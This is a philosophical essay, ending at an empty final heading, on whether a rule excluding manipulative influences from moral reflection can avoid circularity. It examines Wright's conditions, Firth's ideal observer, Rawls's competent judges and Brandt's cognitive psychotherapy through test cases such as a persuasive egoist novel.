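# Can manipulative arguments be excluded from moral reflection without circularity?

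## Why moral reflection needs a rule about which arguments count

Moral reflection means revising one's moral views by considering facts, arguments, experiences and objections, in order to reach views worth acting on. A woman who sees nothing wrong with eating pork might read about how pigs live, try out the principle that causing needless suffering is wrong, and notice that it also condemns her brother's fishing trips, which she accepts. She then has to revise the principle, her view of eating pork or her view of fishing. John Rawls, the American political philosopher, called this kind of mutual adjustment the method of reflective equilibrium. A person starts from judgments about right and wrong, looks for principles that explain them, and revises both until they agree. It is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective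 Equilibrium*.

In the wide version of the method, which Rawls favoured, the person ideally considers every principle that her judgments could plausibly fit, along with all the relevant philosophical arguments. She might give up any of the judgments she started with. Rawls accepted that her sense of justice might change radically, and the philosopher Michael DePaul describes reflection that ends in conversion, say to the worldview of Marx or Nietzsche.

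Many people go further and give what they would conclude after reflection authority over what they think now. One reason is that raw opinions depend a good deal on upbringing, temperament and the mood of the day. Rawls therefore wanted to start only from "considered judgments", those of someone who is reasonably well informed, is not scared or upset, and has nothing to gain from the answer. Another reason, which Lukas Gloor gives in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, is that intelligent and otherwise decent people have often failed to recognize moral catastrophes going on around them, and it would be odd if we were the first generation with nothing left to learn. Gloor calls the resulting strategy "deferring to moral reflection", which means discounting one's present intuitions in favour of the values one would reach if perfectly wise and informed. He thinks the strategy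 makes sense whether or not moral truths exist independently of us, because reflection is the best chance of finding them if they do, and the values a person would reach still matter to that person if they don't.

The same worry about undetected error appears in current arguments about the long-term future. In a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill warned that locking in today's best guesses could make errors we cannot yet see permanent. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that humans should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that revise their values in response to moral argument. One condition for this handover is that the systems' desires change only in response to good reasons. Few people would object to that condition, but applying it requires a way to tell good reasons from merely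 persuasive ones.

### Idealization

Idealization means describing improved conditions, such as full information, under which a person's judgments have authority. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) examines a theory that rests entirely on idealization, which he calls idealizing subjectivism. The theory holds that a thing is valuable relative to a person because an idealized version of that person would value it. Philosophers' proposed improvements include a vivid grasp of the facts, freedom from bias, consistency, empathy and calmness.

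Two of Carlsmith's examples illustrate idealization. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is really a simple robot, without consciousness, built by mischievous aliens. If Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about it in the same way. Denny is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano. He knows that the same money, given to the Against Malaria Foundation, would save several lives in expectation, and he still leans towards the piano. If he vividly imagined what saving those lives means, he would want to donate. In each case the idealized judgment looks better, and much of idealization's appeal is that it makes sense of the thought that a person can be wrong about what to value. But while Alfred lacks a fact, Denny already knows the relevant facts and needs them to sink in, and many influences, good and bad, could be said to help with that.

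### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

Rational persuasion changes someone's mind by offering considerations that the person can assess as reasons. Coercion changes a person's options, usually through force or threats. In 1992, Michael Kligman and Charles Culver described coercive incentives as so strong that one couldn't reasonably expect any rational person to resist them. An armed robber's threat to shoot is an example.

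Manipulation is influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion and that people usually find objectionable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to do one thing when she plans to do another. He has tried giving her reasons and failed, and he is unwilling to use force. He might make her feel guilty about her preference, put her into an emotional state in which his option seems more appropriate than it is, or make her doubt her own judgment so that she falls back on his advice. Most people would call all of this manipulation, but some influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion is harmless. Someone who dresses up for a first date gives little evidence of what he is usually like, and hardly anyone minds. Philosophers disagree about what separates the objectionable cases from the rest.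 Some say that manipulation bypasses reason, others that it tricks or pressures its target, and a few doubt that any definition will fit.

Manipulation threatens moral reflection more than coercion does. Coercion can change what people do and what they say in public, but it seldom changes what they sincerely believe. Manipulation can change the belief itself, and the person may then rely on the new belief in all her later thinking. So people who defer to reflection usually add a proviso that it must be free of manipulation. This proviso is an exclusion rule, a rule about which influences on moral reflection do not count, so that the person sets aside the views they produce. To apply the rule, she needs a criterion, the feature that distinguishes influences that count from those that don't.

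### Why stable conviction is not enough

Without the rule, a person could allow every influence, wait for her views to settle, and trust whatever she still believed. Bad arguments would presumably become less persuasive over time.

Brainwashing is the standard objection to judging moral views by how settled they are after reflection. Philosophers who write about free will often imagine what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation calls global manipulation, in which someone reprograms all or most of a person's mental states, perhaps by directly engineering the brain or by radical indoctrination. If the manipulation is thorough, the victim ends up calm, consistent and sincere, and new arguments don't shake her. Carlsmith observes that with enough tampering one could turn a human being into a creature that wants above all to eat bricks, or to maximize suffering. Two captors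 with opposite doctrines could start with the same prisoner and produce equally settled converts, so we cannot judge from how settled a convert is which doctrine, if either, deserves belief.

Asking the convert whether she approves of what happened to her doesn't help much. If a process convinces her that paperclips are what matters, she will tend to endorse it, because by her new values she would otherwise have gone on wasting her life on other things. She may describe it as having seen the light. A way of reflecting is self-ratifying if it leads those who follow it to approve of it, and in Carlsmith's words, "Self-ratification is too cheap." Very different processes, ending in very different values, can all pass the test. Requiring a conviction to be stable excludes those that fade by the next morning, but not those that a competent indoctrinator could produce.

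The person also cannot protect herself by refusing any influence that would move her far from her present views. That would exclude brainwashing, but it would also exclude every argument that might correct a serious mistake, and she is reflecting in order to correct such mistakes.

The brainwashing cases are far-fetched, but Gloor describes a milder way the same problem could arise. He imagines a person who reflects with the help of an AI adviser and asks it for arguments that many people find persuasive. This search selects for persuasiveness, and an argument can be persuasive for reasons other than soundness. Some of the results might exploit design features of the human mind, even if nobody intends any harm.

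### Three test cases

Almost everyone would exclude brainwashing, but an exclusion rule also has to deal with harder cases. Three imaginary ones are useful because thoughtful people can disagree about each of them.

Carlsmith asks his reader to suppose that a certain novel regularly convinces people to become egoists, who believe that each person should pursue their own interests. The reader thinks of herself as an altruist, but learns to her dismay that the book would convert her too. It contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors. Should her reflection include reading it? One view is that the book is basically brainwashing. Another is that it shows her a more compelling way to live, and she would take this view after reading it. Knowing in advance how she would react doesn't settle whether she should trust the reaction. Gloor gives a similar example of a story like *Atlas Shrugged*,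 Ayn Rand's novel in praise of self-interest, but highly persuasive to most people. The case is difficult because the usual complaints about propaganda don't apply to the book, and because reading novels is an ordinary and respectable part of moral education.

A speaker might be able to convince his listeners of either side of any question. On Monday he persuades an audience that assisted dying is murder, and on Tuesday he could persuade the same audience that it is a right. He resembles Carlsmith's Bob, a fiery orator who can convince you of anything. If Bob convinces you that two plus two is five, you can use arithmetic to discover the mistake, but on a question of pure value you may have nothing comparable to check him against. The speaker's skill is a reason to be suspicious of his arguments, but they may still be good ones, and someone who had read them in a dull textbook would have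 had no reason to discard them.

A hypothetical documentary shows the inside of a slaughterhouse, with genuine, typical footage, accurate narration, and mournful music throughout. Many viewers leave convinced that eating meat is wrong. Animal advocates have made similar films. The music adds no information about slaughterhouses, so one might want to discount its influence. But the case of Denny and his piano suggests that feeling the weight of facts one already knows can improve a judgment, and graphic smoking warnings don't strike most people as manipulative even when they tell smokers nothing new. Rawls, however, wanted judgments from people who are not upset, and these viewers are upset. It is also unclear what a neutral version of the film would be, since the footage would be just as truthful with cheerful music, and silence also creates a mood.

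### The suspected circle

The novel shows most clearly why people suspect that no rule can exclude manipulative arguments without begging the question. The reasoning behind this suspicion has four steps.

1. An altruist wants her reflection to settle whether egoism is a mistake.
2. Where her reflection ends depends on whether the novel counts. If it counts, she becomes an egoist, and if it doesn't, she remains an altruist.
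3. Whether the novel should count depends on whether it corrupts its readers or enlightens them.
4. To know whether it corrupts or enlightens them, she seems to need to know whether egoism is a mistake, which is the question she began with.

If the fourth step holds, reflection leaves people's moral views unchanged. The altruist is sure that egoism is wrong, so she classes the book as a corrupting influence, excludes it and keeps her view. A convinced egoist follows the same steps, classes the book as a help to clear thinking and keeps his view too. Both have apparently followed a rule against manipulation without learning anything about egoism.

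A criterion is circular if nobody can apply it without already accepting some answer to the moral questions under reflection. The fourth step includes the word "seems" because it is a suspicion that someone might refute. It would fail if the novel had some feature that showed whether it was manipulative and that altruists and egoists could both check without first agreeing about egoism. Carlsmith considers whether a suitable way of idealizing a person could be determined independently of her attitudes, by her actual attitudes, or by her idealized ones, and finds problems with all three options.

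The difficulty also arises outside invented novels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation allows that making Tonya feel guilty may not be manipulation if what she plans to do is seriously immoral, even though it looked like a plain case. Irving's words and tone could be the same in both versions of the story, with only the moral status of her plan differing. The same is true of the film. Whether its mournful music suits the footage or makes the killing look worse than it is depends on whether killing animals for food is a grave wrong or a matter of little importance.

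How serious the circularity is depends partly on one's view of moral truth. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view there is a fact about whether the novel leads readers away from the truth, but the altruist can't consult it before she has finished reflecting. Idealizing subjectivists have a further problem, because they hold that an idealized person's attitudes are what make things valuable. We can say that the ideal judge of the time is the person whose judgments match the actual time, because the time doesn't depend on the judge. Subjectivists have no such independent standard for values. They therefore can't say that the novel corrupts its reader by leading her away from her true values until they have specified the process of idealization, and specifying it involves deciding whether to include the novel.

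## How to check whether a criterion is circular

If manipulation is defined as wrongful influence, telling the reflecting person to set aside the views it produces doesn't help with the egoist novel, though hardly anyone would object to the rule. An altruist and an egoist disagree about whether the book wrongs its readers, so both can apply the definition correctly and get opposite results.

In a 2014 essay on coercion, manipulation and exploitation, Allen Wood argued against defining manipulation as a kind of wrong. In his view, a moral argument should identify objective facts about a situation that give us good reasons to condemn or approve of it. Someone who uses the moralized definition can't cite manipulation as the reason an act was wrong, because they still haven't given the facts that would justify the word. Wood therefore preferred a sense of the word that leaves open whether the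 act is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation likewise separates identifying manipulative influence from evaluating it, and notes that any account of why manipulation is wrong presupposes some account of what it is. People who define manipulation as wrongful influence have to decide whether an influence is wrong before they can identify it as manipulation.

Whether a moral definition of manipulation prejudges a moral question depends on the question. Two people who disagree about assisted dying may well agree that it is wrong to lie to an audience, and they could then exclude the lies on both sides without prejudging assisted dying. The definition does prejudge the question when the dispute extends to the ethics of influence, as it probably does between an altruist and an egoist who sees nothing wrong with self-serving lies. So a moral word in a criterion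 doesn't prove that the criterion is circular, and a criterion without moral words may still be circular, since people can use "normal" or "rational" in ways that assume a good deal of morality.

### Wright's provisional equation

The philosopher Crispin Wright developed a more careful test in the 1980s while working on a different problem, whether qualities such as colour belong to things independently of us or depend on how we judge them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains his method, which begins with a puzzle from Plato. Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love an act if and only if it is pious. Socrates thinks the gods love such acts because they are pious, while Euthyphro thinks the gods' love makes them pious. The same puzzle can arise wherever a good judge's opinions match the facts.

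Wright expresses the match in what he calls a provisional equation:

*If conditions C hold, then (x is F if and only if S judges that x is F).*

Here x is the thing judged, F is a quality such as being red, S is the person judging, and C is the set of conditions under which S judges best. In moral reflection, F might be "wrong" or "worth pursuing", and C would include an exclusion rule that keeps bad influences away from S.

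Wright's formula puts the conditions first: if conditions C hold, then x is F if and only if S judges it to be F. He does this because bringing about C can change x, which causes trouble for the alternative formula, that x is F if and only if S would judge it to be F under C. Suppose a red chameleon is sitting on a green carpet in a dark room. S needs light to judge its colour well, but when she turns on the lamp, the chameleon turns green. On the alternative formula, the chameleon was never red in the dark, because S would not have judged it red under good conditions. Wright's formula applies only once the lamp is on, when the chameleon is green and S judges it to be green. The altruist may face a similar problem with the novel. If what is valuable for her depends on her attitudes, an experience meant to help her see her values clearly could change them.

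The equation can be true on either Socrates' view or Euthyphro's, so Wright adds four conditions for deciding between them. One is that anyone who grasps the concept F can know, just by thinking about it, that the equation is true. Another is that the best explanation of why S's judgments match the facts is that the judgments determine the facts. Pain fails this condition, because people are right about their own pains simply by feeling them. The other two conditions restrict how one may describe C, and they are the useful ones for testing an exclusion rule.

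The **independence condition** requires that C presuppose no facts of the kind S is judging. Suppose C required the object's colour to stay the same while S looks at it. The object would then need to have a colour before S judged it, so her judgment could at most report that colour.

The **substantiality condition** requires that C amount to more than "whatever it takes to judge correctly". If C included the clause that nothing prevents S from seeing the true colour, the equation would be trivially true. An equation about the number of stars in the galaxy would be true in the same way if S were an astronomer and C included the clause that nothing prevents S from counting them correctly.

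Colour satisfies both conditions. On Wright's description, the surface is in full view, fairly close and fairly still, in light like that of an unshaded spot outdoors at noon on a cloudy summer's day. The observer has normal eyesight, pays attention, knows which object is in question, has the concept of the colour and doesn't doubt that all these conditions hold. We can check these things without knowing what colour the object is. They also come nowhere near guaranteeing that the observer gets everything right.

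Wright sees no circle in using the word "red" on both sides of the equation, or in requiring the observer to have the concept "red". He isn't trying to define red in other terms, and a person can have the concept without knowing the colour of the object in front of her. Jaffro (2015), in *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, makes the same point about humour. It is harmless to explain that a joke is funny if and only if people in suitable conditions find it funny. The explanation goes wrong if the suitable conditions include having a sense of humour, because that is what it was meant to clarify.

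Wright's 1987 lecture *Realism, Antirealism, Irrealism, Quasi-Realism* distinguishes two senses of "normal". A normal observer might be one whose eyes work as most people's actually do most of the time, or one in whom nothing impedes the capacity to detect red. On the first, statistical reading, a thing is red because of how most of us respond to it. On the second, redness is there to be detected, and we would count an observer as normal because she detects it. An exclusion rule that admits only "normal" or "undistorted" influences has the same two readings, and people can switch between them without noticing.

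### Why "culpably insensitive" fails

In a 1988 paper on moral values and secondary qualities, Wright then tried the method on the judgment that a remark of Jones's was culpably insensitive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his description of a good judge of this question, who examines Jones's motives, the consequences of the remark and what Jones could have foreseen. She makes no mistake about logic or nonmoral fact, considers everything morally relevant and gives the question her full attention. She must also be a "morally-suitable subject", with the right moral principles or "the right moral intuitions or sentiments, or whatever", and have no doubt that she meets all these requirements.

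Moral suitability violates both conditions. It violates the independence condition because we can't tell whether a candidate has the right principles without knowing which principles are right, and those principles probably settle what to think of remarks like Jones's. It also comes close to "whatever it takes", since someone with the right principles, all the facts and no lapses of attention could hardly go wrong. The requirement that the candidate consider everything morally relevant looks suspect too, although it has attracted less attention. If two people disagree about whether it matters that Jones's target was his employee, they have already begun to disagree about the ethics of the remark.

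Wright can't just delete the requirement that a judge be morally suitable. Suppose a callous man knows all the facts, reasons flawlessly and pays close attention. He may still conclude that the remark was fine and that people should toughen up. Without the requirement he counts as a good judge, and few people would accept that his opinion settles the matter. Wright concluded that the comparison between moral qualities and colours is misconceived. We can check whether the conditions for judging colour hold without knowing what colour anything is, but whether someone is fit to make moral judgments is partly a moral question.

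Replacing "morally suitable" with "not manipulated" gives a condition that sounds more like one on eyesight, but it is open-ended until someone supplies a criterion for manipulation. Wright met a similar problem when he applied the method to intentions. A woman who judges that she intends to go shopping is normally right, provided she isn't deceiving herself. There is no complete list of the ways people can deceive themselves, so the proviso seems to exclude every way she could be wrong, and the equation becomes trivial.

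Wright's remedy, in the case of intentions, was to presume that the woman is not deceiving herself unless there is evidence that she is, such as a conflict between her words and her actions. If she says she intends to go shopping and then spends the day in bed, we begin to doubt her. We could likewise presume that a person's moral views are free of manipulation until evidence turns up. But the altruist who has become an egoist acts exactly as she talks. She cancels her donations and says she is glad she did. We would need some other kind of evidence, and to find a criterion we have to work out what that evidence could be.

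### Firth's observer and Rawls's judges

Two American philosophers faced this problem in the early 1950s, and both knew that it would be circular to define a good moral judge as one who gives the right answers.

Roderick Firth's ideal observer theory, published in 1952, holds that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. According to a summary on the website of EPFL, a Swiss university, this observer knows every nonmoral fact, is "omnipercipient", and is disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. Omnipercipience is the power to imagine all those facts vividly, including what each person's experience is like. A disinterested and dispassionate observer has no stake in particular people and no special feelings towards them. Firth excluded moral facts from the observer's knowledge to avoid circularity. If the observer also knew every moral fact, the theory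 would explain rightness as the approval of someone who already knows what is right.

On the surface, this seems to meet the independence condition. But an observer who knows everything and favours nobody still needs some dispositions to approve and disapprove, and in Firth's list these have to come from his being "otherwise normal". If "normal" is meant statistically, the observer has the sentiments common among human beings, which we could in principle discover without settling any moral question, though a vegetarian in a society of meat eaters would want to know why common sentiments should decide the matter. If "normal" means free of moral defects, the criterion is circular again. "Normal" may also fail to pick out a single observer, since an altruist and an egoist could each lie within the normal range.

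Later theorists have filled this gap more openly. Campbell (2018), in a Duke University dissertation, holds that moral value consists in eliciting a suitable response from a spectator who is informed, rational and benevolent. Benevolence makes the spectator's reactions easier to predict, but it also decides the case of the novel in advance. A benevolent spectator is unlikely to approve of egoism, and an egoist could fairly object to the choice of spectator. Richard Brandt instead tried to rely only on facts and logic.

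In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) proposed to find principles for settling conflicts of interest by looking for ones that would explain the considered judgments of competent moral judges. His competent judge is much more like an ordinary person than Firth's observer is. The judge needs only normal intelligence, the knowledge of an average intelligent man, and the facts of the case. He goes by the evidence, looks for reasons on both sides, is willing to reconsider, and tries to allow for his own prejudices. He also has a sympathetic knowledge of the interests in conflict, because he has either experienced them or can imagine what they mean to the people who have them, and he appraises each one as carefully as if it were his own.

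Rawls stressed that nothing in this definition mentions the judge's verdicts or principles. He planned to argue that a principle is reasonable partly because competent judges seem to apply it intuitively, which would be circular if "competent" meant "applies this principle". He also guarded against circularity by counting a judgment as considered only if the judge did not reach it by consciously and systematically applying a moral principle. If a utilitarian decided every case by working out which act would produce the most happiness, his judgments would fit utilitarianism perfectly but would be no evidence for it.

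Rawls also requires a judgment to be stable, which means that competent judges at other times and places decide similar cases in the same way. If a speaker who can argue either side actually turns an audience of competent judges against assisted dying on Monday and in favour of it on Tuesday, Rawls counts neither judgment, and nobody has to decide which speech was misleading. The requirement doesn't help with a speaker who always argues the same side.

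Rawls's list of qualities still contains some ethics. He defended intelligence and open-mindedness by arguing that they help people find things out in any field. That defence is weaker for sympathetic imagination and equal care for everyone's interests. Rawls called these "virtues of moral insight" and held that they only create the conditions in which moral insight, if there is such a thing, is most likely to work. That is plausible for the question of how to divide a scarce good among several claimants, since a person who ignores some of the claims will probably divide it badly. It is much less plausible for the question the novel raises. An egoist denies that he has reason to care about other people's interests as much as his own, so a test that disqualifies him for not doing so presupposes the altruist's view.

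The documentary exposes another assumption in Rawls's standard, which asks for sympathy with human interests. A judge could fully meet that standard without imagining what a pig experiences in a slaughterhouse, yet much of the disagreement among the film's viewers is about whether that experience matters. Alican (2017), in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, makes a broader complaint of this kind, that Rawls's results were more doctrinaire from the start than such an objective-looking method should have allowed. Still, Rawls's precautions were real, since his competent judges don't presuppose an answer about punishment, for instance, which he gave as an example of a troublesome issue. The same definition can therefore be circular for one moral question and usable for another.

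The phrase "fully rational" can conceal moral assumptions too. The philosopher Michael Smith proposed in 1994 that an act is right if fully rational people would want us to do it. Jaffro imagines a man who hates his neighbour's garden dwarfs and believes that fully rational people would want him to keep quiet about them. They might want this because the neighbour has a right to decorate his own garden, because he is hypersensitive about the dwarfs, or because life next door would become unbearable if the complaints started. Each explanation draws on some view about how to treat people. Jaffro doesn't think this circle is vicious in itself, and other philosophers defend similar ones, but he objects that it undermines Smith's account of how moral judgments motivate us. Anyone who wants to exclude all arguments that would not move a fully rational person should first explain which of these considerations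 a rational person responds to.

### Tracking the truth or creating it

What we lose by using a circular criterion depends on which side of Plato's puzzle we take. Suppose that moral truth is independent of our judgments and that reflection tracks it. Wright (1995), in *Truth in Ethics*, compares this picture to pressing a key into wax. If two impressions are so different that no single key could fit both, something went wrong with the wax or the pressing. Likewise, if one reader finishes the novel an altruist and another an egoist, a realist should conclude that at least one of them has made a mistake or is unfit to judge, but can't use a circular criterion to determine which.

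An independent test of the judges might get us around the circle. Wright's example of a frozen pond shows how such a test works for ordinary facts. The ice causes people to believe that the pond is frozen, but it also sends the goldfish to the bottom, makes people slip and brings a thermometer down to zero. If we suspect that a witness has poor eyesight, we can use the thermometer. Wright argues that moral facts have no such effects on fish, thermometers or people's footing, and that they explain things only through somebody's appreciation of them. If he is right, even a realist has no independent way to find out whether readers of the novel see moral facts more or less clearly than other people.

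Now suppose that reflection creates values rather than tracking them, as idealizing subjectivists believe. Then what is valuable for the altruist is whatever she would value after reflecting without manipulation. Suppose we also define manipulation as influence that leads her away from what is valuable for her. If we exclude the novel, she ends up valuing altruism, so the novel would have led her astray and we were right to exclude it. If we include the novel, she ends up valuing egoism, so it led her to her true values and we were right to include it. Both answers satisfy both definitions, and nothing in the theory makes one of them the correct one, whereas for the realist there was a correct answer that we couldn't reach.

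Wright faces the same choice in his own proposal for moral truth, which lies between these views. He suggests that a moral claim could be true if we can justify it at some point and it stays justified however much we add to or improve our information. This doesn't require a final stage of inquiry at which all the evidence is in. But someone still has to decide whether a person who has read the novel is better or worse informed. Wright accepts that, if there are no independent moral facts, we can speak of moral progress only from within a committed moral point of view, and that some moral failings are visible only from there. He doesn't find this alarming, but it means that "improve" can't serve as a neutral criterion among people with different commitments.

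David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) raises a more general objection. We usually prefer judgments made in good conditions because those conditions help people get the facts right, as decent light helps someone read a clock. A theorist who thinks that our responses make things valuable can't give this reason, and so needs another one for giving idealized responses more weight than actual ones. The theorist could reply that actual responses give unacceptable results, since people want things because of silly mistakes, and victims of brainwashing want whatever their captors chose. Enoch considers idealization ad hoc if it is adopted only to avoid such results. His objection bears on exclusion rules because theorists often ban manipulation just to keep out verdicts they dislike.

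David Sobel, an American philosopher who defends subjectivism, replied in 2009 that information has a role even if there are no independent values to discover. A person's concerns are about particular things, and if she is mistaken about what a thing is like, her reaction to it isn't really a reaction to that thing. Carlsmith's example of Alfred and his robot puppy illustrates this. When Alfred learns the truth about the robot, he sees that it was never the sort of thing he cared about, and we don't need a theory of the value of puppies to see why this is an improvement.

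Sobel's reply seems right, and it gives a subjectivist a principled reason to correct false beliefs and perhaps to make true ones more vivid. But it doesn't obviously justify a ban on manipulation. The altruist who reads the novel makes no factual error about what egoists or altruists do, and the novel may even give her a better idea of what an egoist's life is like. A subjectivist who wants to exclude the novel needs a further reason that isn't just a dislike of egoism.

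### Three questions for any criterion

Wright's two conditions and the attempts of Firth and Rawls suggest three questions to put to a proposed criterion.

1. *Does it have any definite content?* A rule that excludes "distorting" influences is empty until someone explains what distortion is in terms other than leading people to the wrong answer.
2. *Can two people with opposed moral views apply it and agree on what it excludes?* They should disagree about the very question under reflection. If each needs to consult his own answer to that question in order to apply the criterion, it is circular.
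3. *Which values does it assume?* It may rely on logical values, such as consistency, on procedural norms about how to inquire, such as hearing both sides, or on moral views about what is right or good.

The question about values is needed because people may agree on how to apply a criterion only because they share certain values. Two people who disagree about assisted dying may apply it in the same way because both are altruists, while an egoist would apply it differently. Almost every criterion assumes some values, but one that assumes only that we should avoid contradictions doesn't take sides on egoism or eating meat. Procedural norms are harder to classify, because an altruist can see Rawls's equal care for all interests as a norm of inquiry while an egoist sees it as a moral doctrine.

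One test case for the rule "exclude appeals to misplaced guilt" is a woman who comes home from the slaughterhouse documentary feeling guilty about the pork chops she ate the night before. She now thinks eating meat is wrong, partly because of her guilt.

If "misplaced" guilt simply means guilt that should not influence her, the rule is empty. A natural and more definite reading is that guilt is misplaced whenever the person has done nothing wrong. But a butcher and a vegan would apply this reading differently. The butcher thinks she did nothing wrong by eating the chops, so he would tell her to disregard the guilt. The vegan thinks she ought to feel guilty. Both rely on their own answers to the question she is trying to settle. Applying the rule requires a moral view about eating meat, so it is circular for her purposes. Changing "misplaced" to "excessive" doesn't help, because the butcher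 and the vegan also disagree about how much guilt she should feel.

On a narrower reading, guilt is misplaced if it depends on a false belief about the facts. Suppose the woman's husband tells her that the chops were made of soy. The butcher and the vegan can both check the packet in the bin, and if it says soy, they will agree that she has no reason to feel guilty about having eaten pork that night. This reading is definite, and it assumes only that people shouldn't base their moral views on factual mistakes, which both of them already accept. It also excludes much less. If the packet shows that the chops were pork after all, this reading doesn't exclude her guilt, including whatever the mournful music added to it.

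## Admitting only facts and logic

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed exposing a person's desires to facts and logic alone, and trusting the desires that survived. His proposal is probably the most explicit attempt at a value-free exclusion rule. By the 1970s, Rawls was asking which principles of justice people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society, and critics complained that the conditions of this choice already favoured liberal democracy. According to Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Brandt was trying to escape that complaint.

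### Cognitive psychotherapy

In Brandt's method, which he called cognitive psychotherapy, a person repeatedly and vividly calls relevant information to mind at an appropriate time. It doesn't require a therapist. One of Piper's illustrations is an adult who can't enjoy relaxation or jokes because he learned as a child to connect play with his parents' disapproval. Whenever he is about to turn down an invitation, he could remind himself that nobody is going to punish him now. If his aversion to play fades, Brandt counts it as irrational, because it depended on a connection that held only in his childhood.

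Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, sets out the information that counts: what the science of the person's day accepts, factual claims that publicly accessible evidence supports, and the principles of logic. The person needs only the items that would have a specific effect on her desires. So a fact is relevant if it would change what she wants, and nobody has to judge whether it is *morally* relevant, whereas Wright's judge of Jones's remark did.

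Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive this treatment or arise from it, and irrational if it would not survive. He applies the test to things people want for their own sake. He then proposes to replace the word "good" with "rationally desired", and in the second half of the book he builds a moral system on the result.

The exclusion rule is in the list of what the therapy leaves out. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, quotes the list and explains that Brandt thought each item could carry values in along with the facts. It is easy to see how:

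- *Someone's prestige.* A student who admires her professor may absorb his opinions together with his information.
- *Evaluative language.* A speaker who calls a patient's death "murder" reports it and condemns it in one word.
- *Rewards and punishments.* Whoever hands them out decides which desires they strengthen.
- *Artificially induced feelings.* Brandt's example is relaxation. A relaxed person may accept things she would otherwise question, and someone else may be choosing what she hears.

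At first sight, the rule seems to meet Wright's demands for conditions that are independent of the answer and have some content. An altruist and an egoist could investigate together whether a statement is an established fact, and whether a desire fades when someone dwells on that fact.

But it excludes most moral arguments, because they contain evaluative language. The woman who eats pork couldn't even state her principle that causing needless suffering is wrong. Brandt answers that she can instead ask what she would want once facts and logic had had their full effect on her. He claims that people can use this replacement to make every "identifiable point" they make with the word "good". Sennett suspects that Brandt would call a point identifiable only if the replacement could express it, in which case the claim is trivially true. Sennett also cites the British philosopher R. M. Hare, who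 argued that moral language prescribes as well as describes. If Hare is right, the woman could learn what she would want after the therapy and still have to decide what to eat.

The ban on prestige isn't neutral in every dispute either. A Catholic who believes that the Church has authority on moral questions sees deferring to it as a way to learn about them, but Brandt's rule treats her deference as contaminating her reflection. She will notice that the rule makes an assumption about moral authority, which two people who both reject the Church's authority won't notice.

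### Desires that facts cannot move

Brandt's definition makes a compulsive eater's desire to eat rational if no amount of vivid reflection weakens it, even though he knows what eating is doing to him. The same is true of the desire to drink in a man who goes on drinking after his family, his employer and his friends have all given up on him.

Brandt anticipated this. He granted that some desires may resist extinction because people learned them so firmly at an early age, and wrote, "By my definition these qualify as rational." He found the implication surprising but not damaging. Sennett thinks it is a serious mistake, since these desires look like clear cases of irrationality. A defender of Brandt might say that the drinker hasn't really taken in the facts. Sennett replies that this is speculation at best, and at worst begs the question by assuming that anyone who took in the facts would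 stop drinking.

Upbringing is a bigger problem for moral reflection than drink. Brandt keeps drugs and threats out of the therapy itself, but a person brings to it whatever desires she already has. Suppose a boy learns to despise the people across the river so early and so thoroughly that nothing he later finds out about them makes any difference. His contempt passes the test, and so do the convictions of the prisoners in the brainwashing cases, if the brainwashing was thorough enough.

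Sennett traces the problem to Brandt's definitions, which make every desire either rational or irrational without arguing against a third category. One could instead call a desire irrational if the therapy weakens it, rational if the therapy creates or strengthens it, and non-rational if the therapy has no effect. The drinker's craving would then be non-rational, which seems about right. But a settled altruism or egoism might be non-rational too, and Brandt's rule would then not answer a question that people badly want answered.

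Sennett also objects that Brandt considers only how a person *does* respond to the facts, not how she *should*. By Brandt's account, a psychotic patient whose desires no facts could change would have only rational desires. Brandt could fairly answer that he was writing about people who function normally. Sennett replies that many of these people also have one or two desires that facts can't change.

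The philosopher Norman Daniels, whose criticisms Sennett reports, thought the therapy was too weak. It leaves mistaken desires in place because Brandt won't allow expert treatment, drugs or systematic rewards. Daniels suggested using stronger techniques on desires that are clearly mistaken. This might help the drinker, but it wouldn't help with moral disagreement, because an altruist and an egoist would each want the other's desires treated.

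Daniels also argued that Brandt could not consistently rest ethical justification on facts and logic alone while requiring a moral code to appeal to people's actual or rational desires. The two requirements do seem to be in tension, because people's desires depend on the society that raised them. A method that starts from those desires lets in that society's values, however strictly it screens what comes later.

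Brandt also had to deal with the opposite danger, that the test would condemn too much. The man who avoids play overcomes his aversion by noticing how the present differs from his childhood. But we learned to like almost everything we like through some such association, and could weaken those likings in the same way. Piper quotes Brandt's own worry that a liking for Christmas carols, affection for one's mother and even the desire for one's own happiness might turn out to be irrational. He replied that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated reflection *would actually* diminish it, not merely because we can imagine it doing so.

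Piper objects that "would actually" still describes an imaginary situation, so the distinction makes no difference. That doesn't seem to follow. We can conceive of a stone dissolving in a glass of water, but we know without trying that it wouldn't. Her stronger objection is that we often can't tell which desires would fade until someone has gone through the therapy. Brandt wanted to say in advance that benevolence is rational, so he needed to predict whether people's benevolence would survive the therapy.

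Piper distinguishes two ways to understand the procedure. On what she calls the democratic interpretation, a desire is rational because it survives, for whatever reason. On the elite interpretation, a desire survives because the person, now that she has the facts straight, recognizes that it was rational all along. The choice between them is Euthyphro's puzzle again. The elite interpretation would not count the drinker's craving as rational, since it persists without his recognizing anything in its favour. But it requires a standard of rational desire that doesn't come from the therapy, and a moral standard is the obvious candidate. Brandt chose the democratic interpretation. Piper concludes that he gained neutrality "at the expense of viability", because no desire comes out as clearly rational.

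### No neutral way to state a fact

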